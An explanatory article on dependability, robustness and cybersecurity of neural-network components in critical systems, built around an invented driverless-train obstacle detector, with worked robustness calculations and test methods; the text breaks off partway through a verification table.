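# Robustness, cybersecurity and dependability in critical AI systems

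## Critical systems, learned components and the language of dependability

A critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury, or serious material or environmental damage. Examples include aircraft controls, railway signalling and radiotherapy machines. Engineers have put software into such systems for decades. In regulated industries, they follow settled standards under which they write down what the software must do and trace each part of the finished program back to that text. A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules someone has written out. Learned components can do things that no one knows how to program by hand, such as recognising a person in a camera picture, but they lack much of the material that the standards require engineers to check.

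Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, report from the train manufacturer Alstom that railways currently apply AI only where safety does not depend on it, which rules out tasks such as detecting an obstacle on the rails. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes safe.trAIn, a project to build a safety argument for a learned obstacle detector that takes over this part of the driver's job on a regional train. At that time, the safety of driverless trains on unrestricted lines was generally an unsolved problem. For driverless freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) ranks obstacle detection as the most important safety-relevant subsystem that uses AI.

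### An obstacle detector on a driverless train

Suppose a regional train runs without a driver. The train and all its figures are invented. A camera at the front takes pictures of the track. A neural network scores each picture from 0 to 1 for the presence of an obstacle, and a short conventional program, the brake logic, applies the emergency brake when the score exceeds 0.5. The train travels at up to 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance from top speed is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or about 247 metres. The designers therefore require the detector to report an obstacle at 300 metres.

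These figures hold only within the operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, speeds and users that engineers design the system for. For the invented train, it might be "one regional line, daylight, visibility of at least 400 metres, no more than 80 km/h". The German rail specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in 2025, formally defines the term for AI systems on the railways. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues illustrate it with a simpler case from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI in critical systems, in which a model looks for welding defects in photographs. Experts set limits on brightness, on rotation (30 degrees either way) and on how far the piece could shift (5 millimetres).

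In *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues observe that developers of AI prototypes often leave the operating domain undescribed, or equate it vaguely with whatever the training data cover. On a train this would be a serious omission. If the training pictures contain no snow, then snow lies outside the domain by accident, and nobody has told the operator not to run the train in snow.

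### From fault to failure

The vocabulary for what goes wrong in such a system is older than the use of neural networks in it. A joint committee of computing specialists began work on it in 1980. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out the version that writers on critical AI still cite. It starts from the idea of service, meaning the behaviour of a system as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what the system is there to do. Three definitions follow:

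- A **failure** is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.
- An **error** is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure.
- A **fault** is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

In time, the order is reversed, with the fault first, then the error, then the failure. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. The resulting error spreads through the component as each wrong value produces others, and the component fails if the error reaches its interface. That failure is a fault for whatever receives the component's output, so the chain can start again one level up.

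For example, while engineers prepare the training pictures for the invented train, their annotation software silently discards every label less than 20 pixels high. With this camera, a person is 20 pixels high at 120 metres and only 8 pixels high at 300 metres. Many training pictures that show distant people therefore count as clear track, and the network learns to treat small upright shapes as background. This is a development fault introduced by a tool, and Avižienis and colleagues expressly include development tools among the sources of faults.

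The fault stays dormant for months because nobody is on the line at long range. Then a walker steps onto the track 300 metres ahead. The picture activates the fault: wrong values arise inside the network and pass from layer to layer, producing a score of 0.1. The network has failed as a component. The brake logic has no fault of its own, but it receives the wrong score and holds the false state "track clear". It sends no command to the brakes, so the detection system as a whole has failed too. The score does not jump until the train is 120 metres away, when the walker is tall enough in the picture. The train then brakes, but it is still travelling at about 57 km/h when it reaches the spot.

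Under the taxonomy, this is a timing failure because the right output came too late. It is also unsignalled because the system gave no warning that the detector had stopped working at long range. If the walker is still on the track, the failure is catastrophic, a term Avižienis and colleagues reserve for harm orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of the service.

An error does not always get this far. The train might have been slowing for a station anyway, or a second sensor might have detected the walker. The freight-train design in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* uses this kind of redundancy, which makes a missed obstacle less likely to the extent that the channels fail independently.

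The word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault also matters, because people can reach different judgements about the same failure. Here the fault could be the software setting, the missing labels or the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An accident inquiry would probably choose the setting, while the engineer who has to get the train running again next week is more concerned with the weights. The taxonomy allows both, because it counts a failure in the tools that create a system as a fault in the system created.

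### The properties and their definitions

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability in two ways. The first is the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. The second is the ability to keep service failures from being more frequent or more harmful than is acceptable. Under the second definition, a system that sometimes fails can still be dependable. Dependability has five attributes, listed in the first five rows of the table.

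| Property | Definition | On the invented train |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service; the usual measure is the share of time in which people can use the system | The detector works when the timetable calls for it |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service; the usual measure is the probability of no failure over a given time or number of demands | No missed or late detection during a month of running |
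| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | Nobody dies, whether on the track or on board |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations to the system | The network's weights are the ones the engineers released |
| Maintainability | Ability of the system to undergo repair and modification | Staff can replace the camera, and engineers can retrain the network |
| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorised disclosure of information | Outsiders cannot copy the weights or the recorded pictures |
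| Robustness | Degree to which a component keeps working correctly under invalid inputs or stressful conditions | Rain on the lens does not change the score much |

Security in this scheme combines confidentiality, integrity and availability. Availability here means availability for authorised actions only, and the "improper" alterations that integrity rules out are unauthorised ones. Cybersecurity is the protection of these three properties against people who try to harm the system. An attack is a malicious external fault in the chain. To succeed, it usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do damage.

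Learned components make accidents and attacks hard to distinguish from inside the system. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from the French defence and aerospace company Thales, notes that either a malicious person or unexpected natural conditions can change an input in a way that produces a wrong output. For example, glare and a patch of paint could each lead a hypothetical detector to the same wrong score.

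In their 2004 paper, Avižienis and colleagues rank robustness lower than most writing on AI does. They list it as a secondary attribute and define it as dependability with respect to external faults.

Later papers do not always report the list accurately, which matters to anyone comparing one system's claims with another's. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, credit the 2004 authors with four sub-attributes: security, safety, reliability and maintainability. This omits availability and integrity and treats security, a composite, as a single attribute. Awadid and colleagues write that the concept has since grown and give seven attributes, but they double count by listing security alongside the three properties that make it up. Laprie, one of the original authors, harmlessly extends the original five to six by adding confidentiality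 in a later set of slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*.

### Why engineers count these properties as trustworthiness

In public debate, trustworthy AI often means AI that is fair and can explain itself. Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, traces the difference in emphasis to two communities. People concerned with the use of AI focus first on whether users and society will accept it, and therefore on explainability, transparency and fairness. People who build critical systems have to get them certified, so they focus on safety, reliability, cybersecurity and robustness. Terrier, who directs research programmes at the French institute CEA List, thinks both views are necessary but expects the second to dominate once AI is used in mission-critical systems. *Engineering Dependable AI Systems*, a paper from the Confiance.ai programme, helps explain why. Most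 AI today delivers services whose failures remain socially and economically acceptable, whereas the builders of a critical system have to supply justified trust, which is almost word for word the 2004 definition of dependability.

The French state launched Confiance.ai to meet that need. According to *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), the programme brought together more than 50 partners for over four years. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales among the founding members. The programme's researchers divide trustworthiness into six broad attributes, which they hope to score and combine: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. This notion is wider than that of the 2004 paper, in which Avižienis and colleagues judged trustworthiness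 and dependability to have essentially equivalent goals. The narrower notion still covers most of the ways an obstacle detector could cause a death.

### Four means

Avižienis and colleagues sort the ways of achieving dependability and security into four groups. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system. On the invented train, a second person checking a sample of the labels might have noticed the missing ones. Fault tolerance stops faults that are present from causing failures, by detecting errors and recovering from them. The second sensor does this, and so does a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches a component in operation and triggers a fallback when something looks wrong. A fallback is what the system does when the component can no longer be relied on, which on a train is often braking.

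Fault removal consists of verification, diagnosis and correction, followed by more verification in case the correction has broken something. The engineers could sort their test pictures by distance, find the misses beyond 120 metres, restore the labels and retrain. The repeat verification is harder with a learned component than with ordinary code, because retraining can change any of the weights, including those behind the cases that the network used to get right. Terrier says that testing remains fundamental but unsatisfactory for such components, because the space of possible inputs is enormous and it is difficult even to define what covering it would mean.

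Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will manifest and what the consequences will be. Fault removal and fault forecasting both provide evidence for an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a required property in a stated environment. Avižienis and colleagues argue that all four means must be used together, because people carry out each of them and none is ever complete.

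### What learning disturbs

Most of this assumes a specification. Testing a program requires deciding whether each output is right, which testers call the oracle problem. When they look for development faults, they generally judge outputs against the specification. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) contrasts ordinary software, where an output that does not match the specification is a bug, with learned components, which have no meaningful specification in that sense. People may disagree about the correct answer for a single input, and developers expect some wrong answers and ask only whether the model fits the problem well enough. Terrier makes a similar point about traceability. An engineer can justify any value in a conventional program by the requirement that produced it, but generally cannot do so for a setting in a neural network.

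The contrast between ordinary software and learned models should not be overstated. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* also cautions against placing them at opposite ends of a scale, and *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) attributes most problems in both to poor requirements. Still, "obstacle" is an unusually poor term to base a requirement on.

Suppose a child in a cardboard robot costume walks onto the invented line and the network returns a score of 0.2. The fault could be in the data, the model or its training, or the written specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treats the written requirements as a deductive specification and the sample data as an inductive one, and judges the data by how much of the requirements they cover. If the requirements cover "any person, whatever they are wearing" but the training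 pictures show nobody in costume, the data are incomplete and the fault is there. If the pictures include correctly labelled children in costume and the network still misses them, the fault is in the model or its training. If the requirements define a person as an upright figure with a visible head and limbs, and the annotators followed that definition exactly, the specification is wrong.

This procedure works only if there is a written specification to consult. Often there is only the instruction to detect obstacles, and the procedure stops at its first step. The software engineer Christian Kästner has proposed treating the model itself as a specification derived from the training data, a view that *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* adopts. On this view, the learned behaviour can be wrong even when the learning algorithm contains no mistake. A picture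 missing from the training data is also a missing requirement, so the difference between a data fault and a specification fault largely disappears.

The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues covers this problem. In it, a service fails either because it does not comply with the specification or because the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". Failure is defined relative to the function, so the missed child is a failure regardless of how the specification is worded. Laprie kept both causes in his later slides, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which adopts his definitions, lists a specification mistake as an example of a fault.

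The second definition of dependability allows for learned components, which are expected to make occasional mistakes. Each mistake is a failure, though the system can still be dependable if its failures are not too frequent or too severe. Someone has to count those failures, and the child in the costume is an easy case because everyone agrees afterwards that the system failed. But if the train brakes hard for a plastic sheet and a passenger falls, the operator may call the stop needless, while a safety engineer may reply that the sheet could have hidden something. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise a failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

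That is good enough for an accident inquiry. It helps much less before the train enters service, because the judgment to test against has not yet been made. The usual substitute is to have people label the test pictures, but this can fail. If the annotation software that discarded the small labels also processed the test set, the test will show no misses beyond 120 metres, and the detector will pass.

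The taxonomy classifies the failures of a learned component correctly, but its category of specification faults is so broad that almost any surprising miss could fall into it. Writing a more detailed specification is part of the remedy. Awadid and colleagues suggest treating the operational design domain as part of the functional specification, which would settle whether the train may run in snow but not whether a walking cardboard box is an obstacle. Terrier notes that even without a definition of the task, engineers can precisely state a set of changes to the input, such as a range of brightness, under which the output should stay the same. They can then try to prove that it does. For example, they can require that a slightly darker picture of the same track gets the same answer without having to define an obstacle.

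## What it means for a learned component to be robust

A robustness requirement might say that a component should give the same answer when the picture of the track is slightly darker. It specifies a change to the input, called a perturbation, and a result that should stay the same despite that change. Published definitions of robustness build on this idea but differ on which changes count, and no system can meet the broadest definition.

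### Competing definitions

The earlier definition of robustness, in terms of invalid inputs and stressful conditions, comes from the 1983 software glossary of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, quotes the same wording from a 2010 standard. Mattioli and colleagues also start from this definition and divide it into error tolerance, which concerns errors in the input data, and fault tolerance, which concerns faults in the component. On the invented train, glare in the camera would test error tolerance, and a failing memory chip would test fault tolerance.

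The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues uses these words differently. In it, the glare itself is a fault, and the error is the wrong internal state that the glare produces. The taxonomy limits robustness to external faults, so its definition covers glare but not a mistake in the detector's own code. The ATIS telecommunications glossary instead defines *system robustness* as a system's ability to keep functioning despite faults in its own parts. Two suppliers could therefore both call a detector robust when one has tested it against external faults and the other against internal ones.

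The broadest definition comes from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". A note in the standard includes hardware failure among these circumstances. Performance here means how well the system does its task, though software engineers often use the word for speed. The software quality website arc42 quotes a related standard that avoids this confusion by using "functional correctness" instead.

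No system satisfies this definition literally. If mud covers the lens, the camera delivers the same black picture whether or not someone is standing on the track. The detector can give only one answer to that picture, so it is wrong in one of the two cases, however well the engineers trained it. Even with a clean lens, someone could test any detector that makes mistakes on only the pictures it gets wrong, and it would score zero. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, cite the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory to make a similar point, that there is always some distribution of inputs on which a model's performance drops.

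ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft of a later part in the same series, repeats the phrase but narrows it by requiring developers to specify the perturbations that the system should withstand, set thresholds and justify them. The draft also distinguishes in-domain robustness, which concerns rare or difficult conditions inside the intended domain, from out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German of Germany, background noise is an in-domain condition and Austrian German is an out-of-distribution one. On the invented line, low sun would be in-domain and darkness out-of-distribution.

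### Robustness of what, and to what

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) start from the common intuition that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output. They consider this too abstract to use because it doesn't specify which changes are small or which output matters. They propose asking two questions about any claim of robustness, and urge the writers of European standards to do the same.

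The question "robustness of what" is about which measure of performance has to stay stable. Two common measures are recall, the share of real obstacles that the detector reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects harmless videos for children, where precision matters more because losing some acceptable videos is better than showing a harmful one. The operator of a shoplifting detector may prefer recall and accept false alerts. Recall also matters more for the train, because missing a person is worse than stopping needlessly.

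The perturbations a system must withstand depend on the use case, the data and the model. A hospital may need a model that copes with a different scanner or radiation dose. Noise, blur and weather affect images, while typing errors and changes of style affect text. Some kinds of model are also more sensitive than others to the same change. Freiesleben and Grote point out that a self-driving car needs protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make the model get them wrong. An epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not need this protection.

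Freiesleben and Grote turn the same thought into a definition with four parts. The target is whatever has to remain stable. The modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance:

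> for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here d measures the difference between two values of the target. The operator "do" comes from the study of causation and means that someone sets the modifier to m instead of waiting for cases where it already has that value. For example, the dark pictures in the railway's archive were mostly taken at dusk, when fewer people may be about and the rails may be wet, so if the detector does worse on them, darkness may not be the reason. Darkening the midday pictures isolates the effect of darkness.

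The definition covers more than altered images. The target can be a single prediction or a separate method's explanation of it. Freiesleben and Grote let the modifier be anything in the development and use of a model that comes before the target. Tamponi and colleagues cite one definition that concerns miscalculated parameters, which would make the network's weights the modifier.

### A requirement for the train

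A robustness requirement for the invented detector could look like this. All its figures are invented.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Target | Recall for people on the track, 120 to 300 metres away |
| Modifier | Brightness of the picture |
| Domain | Every brightness from 40% darker to 40% brighter than the original, for daylight pictures with visibility of at least 400 metres |
| Tolerance | Recall may fall by at most 0.5 percentage points |

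Suppose recall on the unmodified pictures is 99.0%, and the engineers measure it again at four other brightness settings. It is 98.8% at 20% darker, 98.9% at 20% brighter and 98.7% at 40% brighter, all within the tolerance. At 40% darker it falls 1.1 points to 97.9%, so the detector fails the requirement. The average over all five settings is 98.66%, which would have passed, but the words "for all" in the definition rule out averaging. Freiesleben and Grote use this feature to distinguish robustness from uncertainty quantification, which weights each condition by how likely it is and can therefore give a reassuring figure even when a rare condition would be disastrous.

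An ordinary distance treats a gain in recall like a loss, so the engineers should define d to count only losses. They also need a second requirement of the same form for false alarms, because otherwise a detector that reported an obstacle in every dark picture would pass.

### Local and global robustness

Much technical work uses a narrower notion in which the target is the model's output for a single input. Mattioli and colleagues give formulas at two levels. Let M(x) be the output of the model for input x, let d be a distance between inputs, and let δ be the largest change under consideration. The model is locally robust at x if:

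> for every x′: d(x, x′) ≤ δ implies M(x′) = M(x)

Global robustness makes a similar demand everywhere in a set of inputs D. Where a distance s between outputs exists, one can fix a limit ε and require:

> for every x and x′ in D: d(x, x′) ≤ δ implies s(M(x), M(x′)) < ε

The formula means little unless D is the whole range of permitted inputs. If D were only a set of test photographs, it might contain no two within δ of each other, and then any model would satisfy the formula.

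AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, illustrates a local robustness property with a picture that a classifier correctly labels as a car. The property might require the classifier to also label every version of that picture rotated by 5 degrees as a car. This guarantees nothing about other pictures of cars. A global property would give that assurance, but it requires a description of all valid inputs, which is difficult when individual features, such as single pixels, have no meaning of their own and therefore no useful range to specify.

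Robustness does not always require the output to stay the same. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft distinguishes systems that should keep their output unchanged from systems that may change it within a limit. AESIA's example of the second kind is an insulin pump controller, whose dose should respond to the patient's readings but stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits.

### A worked example

The exact size of a linear classifier's safe region can be calculated by hand. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and decides by the sign of the total, called the score. With two inputs, weights w = (3, 4) and constant b = −5, the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and a positive score means "obstacle". At the point (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8.

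The safe radius is how far the point can move in any direction before the answer can change. If the inputs change by (p, q), the score changes by 3p + 4q. The score falls fastest when the point moves directly against the weights, by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of straight-line distance. The score starts at 8, so the safe radius is 8/5, or 1.6. Moving that far against the weights brings the point to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero.

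Now suppose each coordinate can move separately by up to r. In the worst case both fall by r, which lowers the score by 3r + 4r = 7r, so the safe radius is 8/7, or about 1.14. The classifier and the point are the same, but the radius has changed because the guarantee now covers a square instead of a circle, so a robustness radius means very little without its distance measure.

The gap between the two measures widens with the number of inputs. In an invented linear classifier for pictures of one million pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, every weight is 0.001 or −0.001. Each unit of straight-line distance can change the score by at most the square root of one million times 0.001 squared, which is 1, so a picture with a score of 8 has a straight-line radius of 8. If every pixel can change separately by up to a fixed amount, each unit of that amount can change the score by one million times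 0.001, or 1,000, and the radius shrinks to 0.008. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, this is about two levels per pixel, which few people would notice. Random noise of that size would mostly cancel out, but an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can change every pixel so that all the changes move the score in the same direction.

The radius also depends on the input. At (1, 0.6) the score of the two-input classifier is 0.4, and the straight-line radius is only 0.08. With δ = 1 the classifier is locally robust at (3, 1) but not at (1, 0.6). The label can never be globally robust, because however small δ is, some points lie within δ of the line where the score is zero. A move of length δ changes the score by at most 5δ, so the score is globally robust, satisfying the formula with s and ε everywhere, if ε is larger than 5δ.

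### Hard cases

A detector that always answers "clear track" is perfectly robust, locally and globally, because it gives the same output for every picture, but it never stops the train for an obstacle. A detector that always answers "obstacle" is just as robust and never lets the train run. Freiesleben and Grote consider robustness trivial here because the modifier has no causal effect on the target. Robustness is of interest only when a change could have made a difference. Tamponi and colleagues accordingly assume that a system has been trained and tested, and its level of performance established, before anyone measures its robustness.

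The same weakness appears in a more realistic case, when a network makes a mistake. Local robustness compares the output for a changed picture with the output for the original, without checking whether either is correct. When the invented network gives the walker at 300 metres a score of 0.1, it may well do so at every brightness, and it would then count as robust to brightness changes despite being wrong.

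A second difficulty is that a small change to a picture can alter the correct answer. The walker at 300 metres is 8 pixels high and perhaps 3 wide. Replacing these 24 pixels with background, changing each by 0.5, produces a straight-line distance of 0.5 × √24, or about 2.4, from the original picture. Darkening the whole million-pixel picture by a barely visible 0.01 produces a distance of 10. A radius large enough to include the harmless darkening therefore also includes the removal of the walker, and a detector that is locally robust within that radius has to give the same answer with and without a person on the track. Measuring the largest change to any one pixel avoids this particular problem, since the darkening then counts as 0.01 and the removal as 0.5. In general, the domain should contain only changes that leave the correct answer unchanged, and someone who knows railways has to decide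 which those are.

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that if the input space is connected, a model with strict global robustness at a fixed radius can only behave trivially, giving every input the same output. The space is connected if any realistic picture can be changed continuously into any other, passing only through realistic pictures. Suppose the detector classifies one picture as "obstacle" and another as "clear". Because the space is connected, a chain of realistic pictures links the first to the second, with neighbours closer than the radius. Robustness requires neighbours to get the same classification, so the last picture must also be classified as "obstacle", which contradicts the assumption.

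On the invented line, the chain could show the walker leaving the track in one-centimetre steps. The correct answer is "obstacle" for the first picture and "clear" for the last, but no single step looks like the place to switch. This argument assumes that realistic pictures form a connected space, which one could deny and for which Hornischer claims only some intuitive plausibility. The paper's main theorem establishes triviality without this assumption, from four general principles about robust and trustworthy behaviour.

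Any useful classifier needs a boundary, so its labels cannot stay constant within a fixed radius of every input. Hornischer considers letting the radius depend on the input. The linear classifier meets this weaker requirement at every point off its boundary, but the radius can be vanishingly small, and Hornischer judges this version too weak. Hornischer sees a probabilistic version, which smooths the cut-off at the edge of the radius, as a promising start.

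Engineers can also relax the robustness requirement by adding a third answer. Suppose the two-input classifier reports "obstacle" above a score of 4, "clear" below −4 and "unsure" in between. The two outer regions are 8/5 apart, so no smaller change to the input can turn "obstacle" directly into "clear". A train that brakes when the detector is unsure would then be protected against that dangerous switch, but it would stop more often.

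### Accuracy, generalisation, reliability and resilience

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a given set of inputs, while robustness concerns how much such a figure drops when conditions change. In a hypothetical example, a detector whose recall drops from 99% to 97% in rain is less robust than one whose recall drops from 90% to 89.5%, but it finds more people in both conditions. A buyer therefore needs to know both the recall and how much it drops. Training for robustness can also reduce accuracy on undisturbed inputs. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper, argues that judging robustness through measures such as accuracy lacks a theoretical justification. But engineers need to limit how many people a train's detector misses, so a measure that ignored missed people could at most supplement recall.

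Generalisation usually means low error on new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Freiesleben and Grote consider it necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They cite a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. Performance can also fall when only the mix of familiar inputs changes. Suppose the invented detector has a recall of 99.5% around midday and 96% in low sun. If one picture in ten shows low sun, overall recall is 99.15%. Under a winter timetable in which half the pictures show low sun, it falls to 97.75%.

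Robustness has another meaning in learning theory, which can cause confusion. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) proves that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", which roughly means that its average losses on the training and test samples are similar. Weak robustness is a property of the algorithm that produces the model. The theorem does not show that a detector trained on dry days will work in wet weather.

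Reliability, unlike robustness, depends on how often each condition occurs. ISO/IEC (2023) follow a quality model that makes robustness a part of reliability, but either can be poor while the other is good. A detector that fails whenever low sun reflects off wet rails is not robust to that condition, but if this happens for only one minute a year, its reliability hardly suffers. Conversely, a detector that withstands every change of light may be unreliable because its computer keeps crashing. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, observes that people usually interpret confidence in a model's outputs as reliability, and argues that robustness matters as well. A good yearly average, for example, is no reason to trust the first detector during the minute of low sun.

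Resilience has the least settled meaning of these terms. Avižienis and colleagues list it as a synonym for fault tolerance, whereas Laprie later presented it as a separate framework alongside dependability. An ISO/IEC draft on systems resilience (2024) defines it through the ability to provide required capabilities, which emphasises the whole system. Engineers can distinguish resilience from robustness by asking whether the component has to keep working. If mud splashes onto the lens and the detector still finds the walker, the detector is robust. If the detector fails but the train registers the failure, slows down, washes the lens and continues, the train is resilient even though the detector was not robust.

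## Testing robustness to erroneous inputs

A robustness requirement covers every change within its domain, but engineers can test only some of them. In the invented train example, they measured recall at five brightness settings. Test methods differ mainly in what they establish about untested inputs.

### Statistical tests on corrupted or shifted data

The simplest test is to run the detector on labelled images, degrade the images and run it again. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of cameras that help aircraft land, uses a typical design. It applies five corruptions (brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise) at three strengths each to 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, producing 33,180 corrupted images. These keep their original labels because the corruptions do not move the runway in the image. *DRIVE-C* (2026) provides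 similar graded degradations for real road footage.

Simulated fog may differ from real fog, so engineers also run shift tests on photographs taken in the conditions that concern them. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 road images taken on clear days, then tested them, without further training, on 3,134 images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. They measured performance by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, averaged here over cars, buses, trucks and people.

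The best detector, YOLO11m, scored 0.68 on clear days, 0.69 in fog, 0.52 in both rain and snow, and 0.32 at night. All five detectors lost at least half of their clear-day score at night, and the largest loss was 63%. YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 55% on clear days to 36% at night. Faster R-CNN kept a larger share of its clear-day score than YOLO11m did, but scored lower in every condition, including clear days.

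Weather alone does not explain these differences, because the clear pictures come from one dataset and the others from a second, with different roads and cameras. YOLO11m's slightly higher score in fog also suggests that something besides weather affected the results, since fog is unlikely to make detection easier. Some of the samples are also very small. The night set contains 22 trucks, of which YOLO11m found five, and a 95% confidence interval for that recall runs from 8% to 45%.

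Fewer resources exist for testing railway systems. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) introduces the first benchmark suite for railway perception and describes earlier test protocols as poorly defined. In *SynRailObs*, Guo and Rambach (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of weather by testing on an 80-metre site in Chengdu with rain and smog simulators. Their best model, trained on synthetic images of obstacles on the line, scored 63.7 out of 100 in normal conditions, 53.9 in rain, 46.8 in fog and 34.1 in the dark. They consider scores below 50 unacceptable for safety-critical uses. Performance also fell with distance, from around 70 near the camera to about 40 at 75 metres. The hypothetical train must detect a person at four times that distance.

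Guo and Rambach also judged whole 15-second videos by a majority vote over 150 frames, and all their models were then more than 90% accurate. The hypothetical train could not wait for such a vote, because at top speed it covers 333 metres in 15 seconds and would pass the walker before the vote was complete.

A pass in a statistical test supports a claim about average performance on pictures like those in the test set. It doesn't guarantee correct performance on any other single picture, and it gives little evidence about combinations of conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated drive in which extreme weather and a tree partly covering a stop sign together made detection break down. Testing combinations quickly increases the number of test sets needed. For the runway images, covering every pair of corruptions at every strength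 would add 90 test sets to the original 15.

### Metamorphic tests

Statistical tests need correct labels, which the hypothetical train's engineers did not have for distant people. A metamorphic test does not need labels because it only compares the outputs for related inputs. For example, mirroring a picture of the track from left to right does not add or remove obstacles, so the detector should give the same answer for both versions.

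*Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, from the French institute CEA-List, describes AIMOS, a tool the institute developed for such tests. In one trial, AIMOS varied the focus and exposure of photographs within set limits to compare models that inspect the welds on Renault's rear axles. The other trial used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that includes 45 small neural networks. If an intruding aircraft approaches from the left instead of the right at the same angle, the recommended manoeuvre should be the mirror image, so testers can check for consistency without specifying the right manoeuvre for any encounter. AIMOS found 42 of the networks to be more than 95% stable under this test and the other three only 60% to 70% stable.

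AESIA describes a similar test for text, using a system that identifies false complaints. The testers select equal numbers of complaints labelled true and false. They make new versions of each by randomly replacing 5% of the words with words from a general Spanish list, then compare the system's outputs for these versions and the originals. The test addresses the risk that a single keyword causes the system to dismiss a genuine complaint.

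The test changes ten words in a 200-word complaint. If one of them is "not", the correct label may change too, so someone should read the original and altered complaints whenever the system's answers to them differ. The test also does not cover complainants who describe the same events in entirely different words.

As with local robustness, a pass shows only that the answers were consistent for the pairs tried, not that they were right.

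### Searching for the worst input

Random changes rarely include the worst case, as the earlier million-pixel example showed. Projected gradient descent, a standard search method that attackers also use, looks for such a change by calculating how the output responds to each input. A very small network is enough to show how it works:

> y = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂)

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the point (1, 0.5), y is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose that a positive y means "obstacle" and that each input can move by up to 0.6. Near the starting point both relu terms are positive, so y equals 2x₂ and changing x₁ has no effect. The search therefore lowers x₂ in small steps, moving the point back to the edge of the permitted range if a step goes outside it. At (1, −0.1), y is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, and the network no longer reports the obstacle.

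Anyone can confirm that this point is a counterexample by running the network on it once. If the inputs can move by only 0.3, the same search ends at (1, 0.2), where y is still 0.4. This search finds no counterexample, but that does not prove that none exists. In a larger network, the search can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, so testers restart it from many random points.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) shows that a search for counterexamples can miss many that exist. One set of 60 test cases contained counterexamples that its designers had deliberately made hard to find. SuperSimple, a basic tool that searches by projected gradient descent, found none of them, while the competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as true when its sampling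 and optimisation find no violation, a verdict its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Formal verification

Formal verification calculates what the network can output over a whole set of inputs. The simplest form, interval verification, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network instead of a single number. The table shows this method applied to the same network at (1, 0.5), where y must stay above 0.

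| Quantity | Inputs move by up to 0.2 | Inputs move by up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
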